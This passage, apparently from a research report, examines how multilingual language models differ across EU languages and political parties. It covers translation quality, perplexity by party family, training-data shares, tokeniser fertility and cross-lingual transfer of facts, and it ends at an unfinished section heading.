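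The size of a language gap does not carry over from one task to another. In the games, GLM-5.2 kept 61.7% of its English score in Irish. If it answered 80% of agree-or-disagree questions about Irish parties correctly in English, multiplying by 0.617 would give 49% in Irish, slightly worse than guessing. Applying the same loss only to the 30 points above guessing would give about 69%. The game results give no reason to prefer either figure, and the real one could be higher than both. Finding it would require asking the model the same party questions in both languages.

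A language score also can't show whether a model is less accurate about some countries or parties than others. GLM-5.2's German score is the same for voters in Vienna and Berlin, even if the model is far less accurate about Austrian parties than German ones. A Maltese voter can avoid the model's weakness in Maltese by asking in English, but that won't help if the model has no information about what a party stands for.

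## How well models handle the speech of different parties

The European Parliament's debates provide the same political text in many languages and a record of each speaker's party, both of which researchers need to compare languages and parties on equal terms. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* used the debates to test translation and found that quality varied with the language of a speech and the speaker's political group. In a June 2026 follow-up, Lerner and Yvon, who also wrote the first study, measured how well models predict the wording of different parties.

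Both studies test how well a model processes a party's words, not what it knows about the party.

### The same sentences in 21 languages

The translation study's dataset, 21-EuroParl, contains 72,234 sentences from debates held between 2009 and 2011, each in 21 languages. The 1,094 speakers come from 27 countries. The researchers started with about 192,000 speeches, but many supposed translations were copies of the original, and fewer than 38,000 speeches existed in all 21 languages. They then kept only the sentences they could match one-to-one across the languages.

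The translation results don't include Croatian, Maltese or Irish. Croatian became an official EU language only in 2013, and the Parliament had translated few speeches into Maltese or Irish. Among EU languages, every open-weight model in the dialogue games scored lowest in Irish or Maltese, so the translation results probably leave out some of the widest language gaps.

The study tested five open-weight chat models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 between 21 languages, covering all 420 ordered pairs and producing nearly ten million translations. The researchers left out EuroLLM, an obvious candidate for European use, because its developers had trained it on these debates.

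The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with the official version, and COMET, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Neither gives comparable scores for different target languages, so a fair comparison of source languages requires the same target language. When translating into English, Llama-3.1-70B scored 48.7 BLEU from both Spanish and Romanian, but 33.2 from Lithuanian. The sentences had the same content, so the gap of more than 15 points reflects the difference in source language.

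### Combining rankings with a Borda count

The researchers ranked the groups with a Borda count, a method borrowed from voting, because scores from the 420 language pairs aren't comparable enough to average. For each language pair, the group with the worst translations gets 0 points, the next worst gets 1, and so on. A group's final score is its average number of points.

Here is a small example with three groups and three target languages. The BLEU scores are real ones for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over source languages.

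| Translated into | S&D | Greens/EFA | ECR |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.6 (2 points) | 39.9 (0 points) | 40.1 (1 point) |
| French | 31.2 (2 points) | 29.9 (1 point) | 29.5 (0 points) |
| Estonian | 14.5 (0 points) | 15.3 (2 points) | 15.2 (1 point) |
| Average points | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If a model handled all three groups equally well, their order would be random and each would average 1 point. That average would be 3.5 for the eight groups in the full study, and 9.5 for source languages, because each target has 20.

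The method ignores how large a difference is. In the example, S&D gets one point more than the ECR for a lead of 1.5 BLEU in English, and the Greens get one point more than the ECR for a lead of about 0.1 in Estonian.

As a source language, English scored 18.9 for all five models. It ranked first for 18 of its 20 target languages and second for Czech and Slovak, which are closely related. Lithuanian scored between 0.2 and 1.2, and Estonian, Hungarian, Finnish and Latvian never scored above 4.4. Bulgarian ranked above German and French for every model, so the order doesn't simply follow the size of the language.

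English may lead partly because of how the Parliament translates speeches. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) explain in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* that its translators often go through a more common intermediate language. If a translator produced the Finnish version of a speech from the English one, a model that also starts from English is more likely to match it.

Greek shows another weakness of the rankings. It scored 13.8 with the smaller Llama and only 4.0 with the larger one. But the larger model could evidently read Greek, since its translations from Greek into English scored 45.3, among its best. Its translations from Greek into Czech scored 14.7, while those from every other source language into Czech scored at least 20. The model may sometimes have replied in the wrong language, which would be a fault but not a failure to understand the speech.

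### Which groups come out best

The table gives the range of Borda scores across the five models. A score of 7 would mean that a group always had the best translations.

| Group in 2011 | By BLEU | By COMET |
|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL (left) | 1.1–1.4 | 0.3–0.9 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 4.8–5.2 | 5.2–5.8 |
| Greens/EFA | 3.4–3.8 | 1.1–1.6 |
| ALDE (liberal) | 4.7–5.1 | 4.5–5.3 |
| EPP (centre-right) | 4.4–5.2 | 5.8–6.7 |
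| ECR (right) | 3.0–4.2 | 3.2–4.3 |
| EFD (Eurosceptic right) | 2.8–3.3 | 3.4–4.5 |
| Unattached members | 1.5–2.2 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Equal treatment | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Translations of speech from the EPP, S&D and ALDE scored highest, and those from the left group and unattached members scored lowest. Scores do not fall steadily from left to right, so they do not match the left-leaning pattern that researchers often report when they ask chat models for opinions. The Greens score about average on BLEU but close to the bottom on COMET. The study used only automatic scores, so people would have to rate a sample of the translations to resolve this difference.

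Translation quality differs little between parties when measured in BLEU points. Llama-3.1-70B translated S&D speeches better than those of the left group into all 21 languages, but by an average of only 1.4 points, ranging from about 0.5 in Estonian to 3.2 in Portuguese. The speaker's language mattered far more than the speaker's party. For translations into English, the best and worst source languages were more than 15 points apart, compared with 1.8 points for the best and worst groups.

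The ranking of parties also varies with the target language. The study describes the party pattern as similar across target languages, and the left group came last in 14 of the 21. But the Greens came first for translations into Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian and Lithuanian, and third from last for translations into English. The differences between parties within each language are small enough that this could be a quirk of the metric. Still, testing party gaps only in English would have led to the wrong conclusion about how well this model translates the Greens into Latvian.

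Differences between groups were statistically significant in at least 304 of the 420 language pairs by BLEU and 403 by COMET. But every pair uses the same sentences, so the results are far from independent, and the number of pairs can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The dataset also records each speaker's country, but the study did not compare countries, so it provides no evidence of a country gap.

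### Topic, original language and style

Differences in topic are unlikely to explain the whole gap between parties. Some subjects are harder to translate, and one group may talk more about fisheries while another talks more about banking. The researchers used the parliamentary committee attached to each speech as a rough guide to its topic. After they accounted for committee, party still had a significant effect in 255 to 331 pairs by BLEU, depending on the model, and in at least 405 by COMET. However, there are only 25 committees, and two groups can discuss very different things within the same one.

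The original language of the speech is a more serious rival explanation for the party gap. Only one of the 21 versions of each sentence is what the speaker said, and the translations tend to be plainer. The groups also draw their members from different countries, so they differ in how often they speak each language. After the researchers accounted for the original language, how much of the party effect remained depended on the metric. By BLEU, it was still significant in 179 to 287 pairs, and in fewer than half for the smaller Qwen3. By COMET, it again held up in at least 405.

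Differences in speaking style might explain the gap between parties, and no study has ruled this out. Yang and colleagues suggest that far-left speeches may use a wider vocabulary and more abstract reasoning than far-right ones, but they did not test this. Members of the largest groups may also use more of the Parliament's stock phrases, which are common in the models' training data. A future study could compare sentences matched for length and for how common their words are. If the gap disappeared, it would be due to how members speak rather than to their politics.

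Word structure cannot explain the party gap, because every group's sentences appear in the same 21 languages. It could contribute to the language gap, because Lithuanian and Finnish words take many endings and each form therefore appears less often in training text. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that models do worse on languages such as Turkish, which build words from many parts, than on languages such as English. The difference shrank most when the training texts were the same size, after adjusting for how much storage each language needs for the same content. A survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, attributes most such differences to training data and to how models split words. Lithuanian grammar is therefore probably a smaller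 obstacle than the language's Borda score suggests.

### Perplexity and bits per character

Translation tests need an official translation for comparison, and most national political texts don't have one. The follow-up study needed only the original texts. The researchers fed each model a party's words and measured how much probability it gave to each actual next token.

Perplexity (PPL) expresses the result per token, and bits per character (BPC) expresses it per character. For a text with L tokens and C characters:

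PPL = 2^(−log₂ P ÷ L)

BPC = −log₂ P ÷ C

P is the probability of the whole text, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Lower PPL and BPC mean that the model predicted the text better.

Suppose a model splits "lower fuel taxes" into "lower", "fuel", "tax" and "es", and gives these tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Multiplying them gives 1/256, and −log₂ of that is 8 bits. Over four tokens, the perplexity is 2^(8 ÷ 4) = 4, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The phrase has 16 characters, counting spaces, so it takes 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 bits per character.

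A different model might treat "taxes" as one token. If it gave the whole phrase the same probability, its perplexity would be higher, at about 6.3, because the 8 bits would be spread over three tokens. Its bits per character would still be 0.5. Perplexity is therefore not a fair way to compare models that split text differently.

Bits per character is also hard to compare across languages because spelling varies. The German word *Putsch* has six letters, while its Czech equivalent, *puč*, has three. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked parties within each language and combined the rankings with another Borda count, so their results can show gaps between parties but not between languages.

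### Party families in ten languages

The study used the same five models in base and instruction-tuned versions, ten in all. The texts were election programmes since 2018, debates in national parliaments since 2022, and the 2011 European Parliament sentences. Together they cover 37 languages, including Croatian but not Irish or Maltese.

Longer texts are easier to predict per character, so for the national collections the researchers sampled a similar mix of text lengths from each party. After this correction, predictability differed significantly between parties in most languages. The exceptions were mostly languages with few texts, such as Icelandic.

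For ten languages, the election programmes covered five party families. A score of 4 would mean that a family's programmes were the most predictable in every language.

| Party family | Range across ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |
| Equal treatment | 2.0 |

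In most languages, the models predicted the programmes of nationalist parties worst or nearly worst. Every model predicted social democratic programmes best overall, except tuned Gemma, which predicted conservative programmes slightly better.

The sample includes parties from outside Europe. One of the ten languages is Hebrew, and the English and Spanish collections contain 49 and 48 parties, far more than Ireland, Malta and Spain could account for. Differences between countries may therefore affect the English and Spanish rankings.

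Portuguese has plenty of text in both national collections, and Lerner and Yvon examined its nine parties individually. They conclude that models predict the Socialist Party best, and the far-right Chega and the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda worst. Their figures fully support only the conclusion about Chega, whose programme was the least predictable for all ten models. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B needed about 20% more bits for a passage from Chega's programme than for one from the Socialists' (an average of 141 compared with 117).

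PAN, a small party focused on animals and the environment, usually had the most predictable programme. In parliamentary speeches, the Communists were about as predictable as the Socialists, and Bloco was in the middle. Chega, the conservative CDS and the left-wing Livre had the least predictable speeches. A party can therefore be small or radical and still be easy to predict, and its ranking can differ between programmes and speeches. Livre has had only a few members of parliament, so one person's way of speaking could account for much of its result.

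### Before and after instruction tuning

Perplexity, unlike questionnaires, also works on base models, so Lerner and Yvon could check whether the party gap existed before instruction tuning. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-70B on European Parliament sentences, next to the translation ranking from the first study.

| Group | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, tuned | Translation score (COMET) |
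|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 17.7 | 20.4 | 5.5 |
| EPP | 17.8 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| EFD | 17.9 | 20.5 | 3.4 |
| GUE/NGL | 19.7 | 22.7 | 0.3 |
| ALDE | 20.6 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Greens/EFA | 21.0 | 24.4 | 1.1 |
| ECR | 21.6 | 24.9 | 4.3 |
| Unattached | 21.7 | 25.2 | 2.4 |

Tuning raised perplexity by about 15% for every group and left the order of the groups almost unchanged. The correlation between the base and tuned results was 0.99 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Gemma. Pretraining is therefore almost certainly the reason these models predict some groups' speech better than others'. Tuning can still change a chat model's answers about a party, including its refusals.

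Sentence length may explain part of the differences, because the study did not match the European Parliament sentences for length. If S&D and EPP members spoke in longer sentences, that alone would lower the models' perplexity on their speech.

Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations, but not consistently. The liberals had fairly high perplexity and good translations, while the left group had lower perplexity and the worst translations. Across the models, the correlation between perplexity and COMET rankings ranged from −0.43 to −0.88, and with BLEU from −0.26 to −0.74. With only eight groups, a correlation weaker than about 0.74 could easily be due to chance, and most of the correlations were weaker than that. The correlation was stronger when the model was given the source sentence before predicting its translation, which is closer to actual translation.

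### What this means for factual accuracy

Llama Chat's questionnaire results were better for the Greens than for the EPP's parties, even though the Greens' speech had higher perplexity. The comparison is rough, because Llama Chat is a different model from the one used to measure perplexity and the party positions were more recent. Still, high perplexity need not mean poor knowledge of a party, since a party's policies can be predictable even when its wording is unusual.

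There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that perplexity mixes up whether a model is right with how confident it is. For yes-or-no questions, where a is the model's accuracy and c is the probability it always gives its chosen answer, their formula amounts to this:

PPL = 2^(−a × log₂ c − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − c))

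A model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident has a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a perplexity of about 1.8. The less accurate model has the better (lower) perplexity because the other one is very confident even when it is wrong.

A more direct test of knowledge would compare the probabilities a model gives to a true and a false statement about the same party. For the invented Coastal Union, the statements could be "supports free transport for under-25s" and "opposes free transport for under-25s". How well the model predicts the party's speeches doesn't show which statement it gives the higher probability.

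Poor translation matters more directly for reasoning tasks, where a tool has to read what a party wrote. GPT-4o predicted votes less accurately from translated speeches, but Yang and colleagues do not report the drop by political group, so it isn't clear whether accuracy fell most for the groups with the worst translations.

Cunningham and colleagues tested summaries, which are closer to what a citizen might use. They had five models write English summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared that with the original speech. The summaries represented speakers of less-resourced languages less faithfully, even when the models worked from the official English translations. Some of the loss may therefore come from those translations, or from comparison software that works less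 well in those languages.

The models also summarised left-of-centre parties' speeches better, mainly because they left out more of what other parties said rather than misstating it. In the translation results, by contrast, the centre-right EPP did as well as S&D. Ordinary summaries by the two open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, were too poor to reveal a party gap because they left out many of the speakers in the middle of a debate, whatever their party.

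A text can also score well on an automatic metric while reversing a speaker's position. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up debate about buying doughnuts. Swapping the views of a supporter and an opponent lowered a word-overlap score from 0.86 to 0.58, while an accurate paraphrase lowered it to 0.07. In *Biases in Translation*, Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026) checked translations by twelve multilingual models for changes of stance and found that no model reliably preserved the writer's opinion in every language direction tested. In an election guide that translates party programmes, omitting a single "not" could do more harm than a gap of one or two BLEU points between parties.

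## How uneven training text produces the gaps

A model can recall a party's position only if its training text contained it. Someone has to have published the position, and the developer has to have included enough text in the language it was published in. The tokeniser, which splits text into pieces called tokens, then uses more tokens per word in some languages than in others. The position also has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. If a voter asks in a different language from the one the model learned the position in, the model has to be able to use it in the language of the question.

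### How much text each language has

FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages, contains about 4.6 billion documents in languages other than English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who took most of Apertus's non-English text from it, list its 40 largest languages. These are some of the EU's official ones:

| Language | Documents (millions) | Share of FineWeb-2 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 427.7 | 9.36% |
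| Spanish | 405.6 | 8.88% |
| French | 332.6 | 7.28% |
| Polish | 138.3 | 3.03% |
| Swedish | 45.3 | 0.99% |
| Croatian | 20.6 | 0.45% |
| Lithuanian | 12.4 | 0.27% |
| Estonian | 9.6 | 0.21% |
| Latvian | 7.8 | 0.17% |
| Irish, Maltese | below 7.8 each | below 0.17% each |

Seven languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Dutch) account for about 40% of the collection. The fourteen other official languages on the list together make up about 10%.

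English is in a separate collection and has far more text than any of them. Hakimov and colleagues put it at roughly 35 trillion words, compared with fewer than 30 billion each for Latvian, Estonian and Slovenian, and fewer than two billion each for Irish and Maltese, so English has more than 17,000 times as many words as Maltese.

A language's share of the training text is a poor guide to how much of that text concerns a particular country. Much Spanish and Portuguese text comes from Latin America, and German text covers Austria as well as Germany. Three of Switzerland's languages, German, French and Italian, make up 21% of FineWeb-2, but the Apertus team found only about 1.8 billion tokens from pages with Swiss web addresses in a quality-filtered version. A model can therefore write excellent German even if its training data contained very little about Swiss politics.

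### How much of it developers use

Developers can train a model on a different mix of languages from the one they find on the web by repeating text in a small language (up-sampling) or discarding text in a large one (down-sampling).

When the total amount of training text is fixed, more English means less text in other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a series of training runs with about 100 billion tokens each. Bulgarian got 7.7 billion tokens when there was no English, 3.9 billion when half the text was English, and 0.8 billion when 90% was English.

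Some developers have disclosed their choices. Multilingual text made up about 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models, which include Llama 3.1, according to the company's 2024 technical report. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes a European model trained on all 24 official EU languages, whose developers down-sampled English and up-sampled everything else. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) reports an even lower share of English in the second phase of its model's training.

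| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | not given separately | about 8% |
| Apertus, first stage | 56% | 41% |
| Apertus, last stage | 54% | about 34% |
| Teuken-7B | 41.7% | most of the rest |
| EuroLLM-9B, second phase | 32.5% | about 60% |

The Apertus percentages come from the published size of each dataset. The share of other languages fell in the later stages as the team added more code and mathematics.

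Small languages can get very little text even when a training mix contains little English. English, German, French and Spanish supply about two-thirds of the tokens in Teuken's mix. Apertus kept its non-English languages roughly in their natural proportions, so Lithuanian got about 0.27% of the 40% that was not English, or one token in 900. That would be about 16 billion of its 15 trillion tokens, assuming Lithuanian documents are of average length. If Meta had divided Llama's 8% non-English share in the same way, Lithuanian would have got about one token in 4,600.

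The quality of the training text also differs between languages. For 20 large languages, including 12 official EU ones, the Apertus team used a classifier to select structured, informative pages, keeping the best 33% at first and the best 10% later. For the rest, including Lithuanian, Romanian and Finnish, they kept the same proportions but chose the pages at random. A German page in the training text is therefore more likely to contain useful facts than a Lithuanian one.

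Filtering for copyright and consent also removes text. Apertus excludes all pages from any site that had blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers by January 2025, even pages collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages, with most of the losses in the larger European languages. If news sites block crawlers more often than other sites do, the share of political text removed will have been higher than these averages.

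### How a tokeniser splits words

Token fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Hakimov and colleagues measured fertility, the average number of tokens per word, on Wikipedia articles about the countries where each language is spoken. English had a fertility of about 1.4 with almost every model, so most words stayed whole. Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Dutch and German ranged up to 1.9. Finnish, Maltese, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Hungarian and Greek were between 2.6 and 3.1.

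The cause is again largely the training text. A tokeniser has a limited vocabulary, which developers usually fill with the most common character sequences in a sample of text, so a common English word gets its own entry while a Maltese word is split into fragments.

Suppose an election guide adds 3,000 words from party programmes to each prompt. The table compares English with Maltese, which has a fertility of about 3.0 tokens per word. It uses GLM-5.2's July 2026 price of $1 per million input tokens and Apertus's limit of 65,536 tokens.

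| | English | Maltese |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for 3,000 words | 4,200 | 9,000 |
| Cost of reading them for 10,000 questions | $42 | $90 |
| Words that fit within the limit | about 46,800 | about 21,800 |

Higher fertility also makes a small share of the training text even smaller when counted in words. At 2.8 tokens per word, 16 billion Lithuanian tokens are about 5.7 billion words. The same number of English tokens would be more than 11 billion words.

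However, counting tokens per word exaggerates the difference for some languages. Finnish uses endings where English uses separate words, so a Finnish text usually needs fewer words for the same content. The cost of running the dialogue games is a useful check. With GPT-5.4, all the games together cost $24.70 in English, $30.20 in Finnish (22% more) and $33.10 in Maltese (34% more). They cost $53.60 in Lithuanian, which tokens per word can't explain, because Lithuanian words split into about as many tokens as Finnish ones. Across all the models and languages, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English.

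A fairer measure counts the tokens each language needs for translations of the same sentences. The Apertus team did this for 55 languages when choosing among four tokenisers. They summarised the inequality with a Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens and rises towards one as the counts become more unequal. For two languages needing 1.4 and 3.0 tokens, it would be 0.18. The team chose the tokeniser with the lowest coefficient, but their 55 languages did not include Croatian, Irish, Lithuanian, Maltese or Slovenian.

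A poor tokeniser is probably not the main reason for poor results. Apertus 1.5, Nemotron-3-Ultra and Mistral-Large-3 use the same tokeniser, but their Lithuanian game scores were 16, 46 and 26. Claude Opus 4.8 splits words into about 50% more tokens than the median model and still beat every open-weight model in every official EU language. Hakimov and colleagues treat high fertility (many tokens per word) as a symptom of neglect, not a cause of low scores. High fertility does make a service in Maltese more expensive.

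### How often one position appears

Suppose Lithuania had a party called the Amber League. It wants Ukraine to join the EU, which foreign newspapers often mention, and it wants a cap on rents, which interests almost nobody outside Lithuania. The page counts below are invented. The developer keeps a third of the pages in each language, as the Apertus team did at first.

| Pages stating the position | Ukraine | Rents |
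|---|---|---|
| English, on the web | 3,000 | 6 |
| Lithuanian, on the web | 300 | 150 |
| English, in training | 1,000 | 2 |
| Lithuanian, in training | 100 | 50 |

The model has 1,100 chances to learn the position on Ukraine and 52 to learn the position on rents. A similar table for a German party would have larger numbers in nearly every cell, whichever language the voter used, and this difference produces the country gap. The language gap comes from the difference between the English and Lithuanian rows.

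Neither comparison explains a gap between two parties from the same country, such as Mixtral's gap between Fratelli d'Italia and the Greens and Left Alliance. That kind of gap depends on how often the training text states the party's particular position, compared with how often it repeats the party's general reputation. A model trained on text with "far-right" beside a party's name 10,000 times may give the stereotypical answer even if 20 pages contradict it.

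How often a subject appears in training text can differ greatly between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of people, places and other subjects, some known worldwide and others rooted in the Persian-speaking world. In their Persian training text, the two groups were about equally common, with medians of 35,000 and 40,000 mentions respectively. In the English text, the median was 196,000 for the worldwide subjects and 284 for the Persian ones.

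### Using a fact in another language

Researchers have known for some time that language models don't reliably use facts learned in one language when answering in another. The Amber League's 50 Lithuanian pages on rents may therefore help a voter who asks in English less than one who asks in Lithuanian.

*Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021), an early study, tested mBERT, a small model trained on 104 language editions of Wikipedia, by having it fill in blanks in sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". In 32 of 53 other languages, the model scored less than 60% of its English score on the same facts. Its answers also leaned towards the country of the language. Asked where various things were created, it most often answered "Italy" when the question was in Italian, "Germany" when it was in German, and "the Netherlands" when it was in Dutch.

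mBERT is far weaker than today's chat models, but the problem has outlived it. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for facts that a model was likely to have met in only one language. They chose Wikipedia articles that existed in one of 12 languages and not in the other 11, wrote 384 questions from them, and translated each question into all the other languages. One question asked who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, which is well known in Germany and hardly mentioned elsewhere.

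They reported two scores. The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the original language and in the language tested. The transfer score leaves out questions that the model gets wrong in the original language:

transfer = right in both languages ÷ right in the original language

The last column shows the share of questions that the model could answer in the original language, which is the overall score divided by the transfer score.

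| Model | Weights | Overall | Transfer | Right in original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Closed | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | Open | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Open | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

The closed models did better on both parts of the task, but their larger advantage was in having learned the facts. True transfer may be lower than the table suggests because, judging by the total number of test items, the scores seem to include each question in its original language, where transfer is perfect by definition. Without those items, Olmo's score would fall from 17% to about 10%, and GPT-4o's from 67% to about 64%.

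The comparison included only small open-weight models, so it doesn't show that open-weight models in general transfer facts badly. In tests of seven Qwen 2.5 models, transfer improved quickly with size up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger scored only about seven points higher on transfer. The overall score kept rising because the larger models had learned more facts.

### Why transfer fails

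A shared alphabet seems to help models transfer facts between languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred facts well among languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the European ones. Its worst result was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. Names often look the same in languages that share an alphabet, which may help the model connect what it has read about them. Small spelling differences can still make this harder. Kassner and colleagues note that mBERT's tokeniser has a single token for "Hamburg" but splits the French "Hambourg" in two. Lithuanian adds its own endings to foreign names, which could cause the same difficulty.

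Sometimes the model has learned a fact but doesn't recall it. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the information came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the original Wikipedia article raised the score to 75.8%, and putting the article's text in the prompt, still in the original language, raised it to 96.0%. The model could therefore read the foreign text almost perfectly, and mostly had trouble recalling what it had learned.

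These experiments have to assume what was in the training text, but Oji and colleagues controlled it. They started with a small model trained on English, then trained copies of it further on Persian text. For one copy, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the subjects in a 500-fact test. Any facts about those subjects that this copy could recall in Persian should therefore have come from its English training. Each test question had one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

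| Persian training text | Right answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming the subjects | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% |

Removing the relevant sentences eliminated most of the model's gain from Persian training, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference. The model trained without Persian scored 26.0%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing, so only the further increase to 32.4% suggests transfer.

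Facts that the model got right in English transferred better when English text mentioned their subjects more often. Those about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred. Even for subjects with between one and ten million English mentions, the model got only 51% right in Persian, compared with 82% when its training text also covered them in Persian.

Easier questions hid gaps in the model's knowledge. Its score rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when the wrong answers were chosen at random instead of for plausibility, because a Persian name is often enough to pick out an Iranian city. A model may be able to guess the answer to an agree-or-disagree question about a well-known party in a similar way.

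The result may be too pessimistic for Europe because Persian, unlike most EU languages, doesn't share an alphabet with English, and because the model had only 572 million parameters. No one has repeated the experiment with Lithuanian or with a large model.

### The country's own language or English

A voter asking about a small country might get the best answer in that country's language, in which most of the relevant text is written, or in English, which the model handles best. Hupkes and Bogoychev measured the difference by asking their locally written questions in both the original language and English translation.

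| Model | Advantage of the local language |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, base | +6.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +6.1 |
| GPT-4o | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | +0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | −2.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, chat | −5.4 |

These averages combine very different results for individual languages, which for Gemini ranged from about 10 points in favour of English to 16 points in favour of the local language. Questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu became relatively easier when translated, which suggests that the models were limited more by their command of those languages than by a lack of facts.

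Models often answered a question correctly in the local language or in English, but not in both. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one language, the best models got only 46% right in both. Combined with Gemini's average scores, that means Gemini answered very roughly 20 of every 100 questions correctly in both languages, 15 only in the local language and 9 only in English.

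The Amber League's two positions show how this can happen. Let E be the chance that the model learned a position from English text, L the chance that it learned it from Lithuanian text, and t the chance that it can use in one language a fact learned only in the other. If these chances are independent, the probability that it can recall the position in Lithuanian is

K = L + (1 − L) × t × E

Swapping E and L gives the probability in English. When the model can't recall the position, it guesses and is right half the time, so its expected accuracy is K + (1 − K) ÷ 2.

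Suppose E is 80% and L is 40% for Ukraine, while E is zero and L is 30% for rents.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, t = 40% | 92% | 80% |
| Rents, t = 40% | 56% | 65% |
| Ukraine, t = 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Rents, t = 90% | 64% | 65% |

When knowledge transfers poorly between languages, the model is more accurate in English on the position that foreign newspapers cover and in Lithuanian on the local one, about rents. Good transfer almost removes both gaps, but overall accuracy on rents stays near 65% because the model usually never learned that position. A questionnaire that mixes both kinds of statement could show no language gap on average while still giving voters different answers in the two languages.

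### Scarce text or too little effort

Hakimov and colleagues compared scores in the dialogue games with the amount of public web text in each of their 30 languages. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. ρ was 0.72 for the open-weight models, and 0.03 and 0.06 for the two closed models.

They also tested whether performance follows money. For each language, they added up the economic output of the countries where it is official, counting only the share of people who speak it:

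economic weight = sum over countries of GDP × share of the population speaking the language

A country with a GDP of $100 billion where 80% of people speak a language would contribute $80 billion to that language's total. The correlation with this measure was positive for all seven open-weight models, from 0.22 to 0.78, but statistically significant for only two. For the two closed models, it was −0.13 and −0.02.

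One explanation is that a model can't do well in a language with hardly any training text. The other is that developers could make models work well in such languages but have little commercial reason to try. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, because richer countries also produce more web text.

The closed models are the best evidence that effort matters. GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, so nothing about the language itself prevents a model from handling it. But the developers of closed models don't disclose their training text. They may have licensed or generated far more Maltese than the public web contains, in which case their effort went into making the text less scarce. The near-zero correlations also call for caution, because some of GPT-5.4's lowest scores probably came from faults in the games, which could hide a weak relationship between scores and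 the amount of text.

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better in Maltese than in Irish, even though both languages have very little text on the public web. The amount of public text can't explain a difference that large.

Croatian and Serbian are weaker evidence than their averages over all nine models suggest, because those averages include two closed models. In those averages, Serbian scored above Spanish with a seventieth of the web text, and Croatian scored above Portuguese with a tenth. Among the seven open-weight models, Serbian averaged 46.8 to Spanish's 47.9, and Croatian averaged 48.0 to Portuguese's 47.7. Spanish and Portuguese would probably both have come out ahead without the apparent fault in their versions of Clean Up.

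The gap is much smaller than one would expect from the difference in text. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are so similar that a model can probably learn much of one from the others. FineWeb-2 has 20.6 million Croatian documents and 19.4 million Bosnian ones, which may help with Serbian, especially in the Latin alphabet that the games used. Counting each language separately therefore understates how much useful text there is for each. Maltese and Irish have no such close relative among the larger EU languages.

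Apertus 1.5 8B had the lowest score of the nine models in all 30 languages, even though its developers have made multilingual training a priority. It scored only 21 in English. It has 8 billion parameters, while the largest model tested has 675 billion, so its results can't separate the effect of its training text from that of its size. A fair test would compare it with a model of the same size, trained for as long on mostly English text.

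Developers' efforts are also likely to improve a model's language skills more than its knowledge of political facts. A developer can teach a model Maltese grammar by translating English text into Maltese, and that may be enough for the model to play a word game. But the translations won't include a Maltese party's housing policy unless the English text did.

### More text in the right languages

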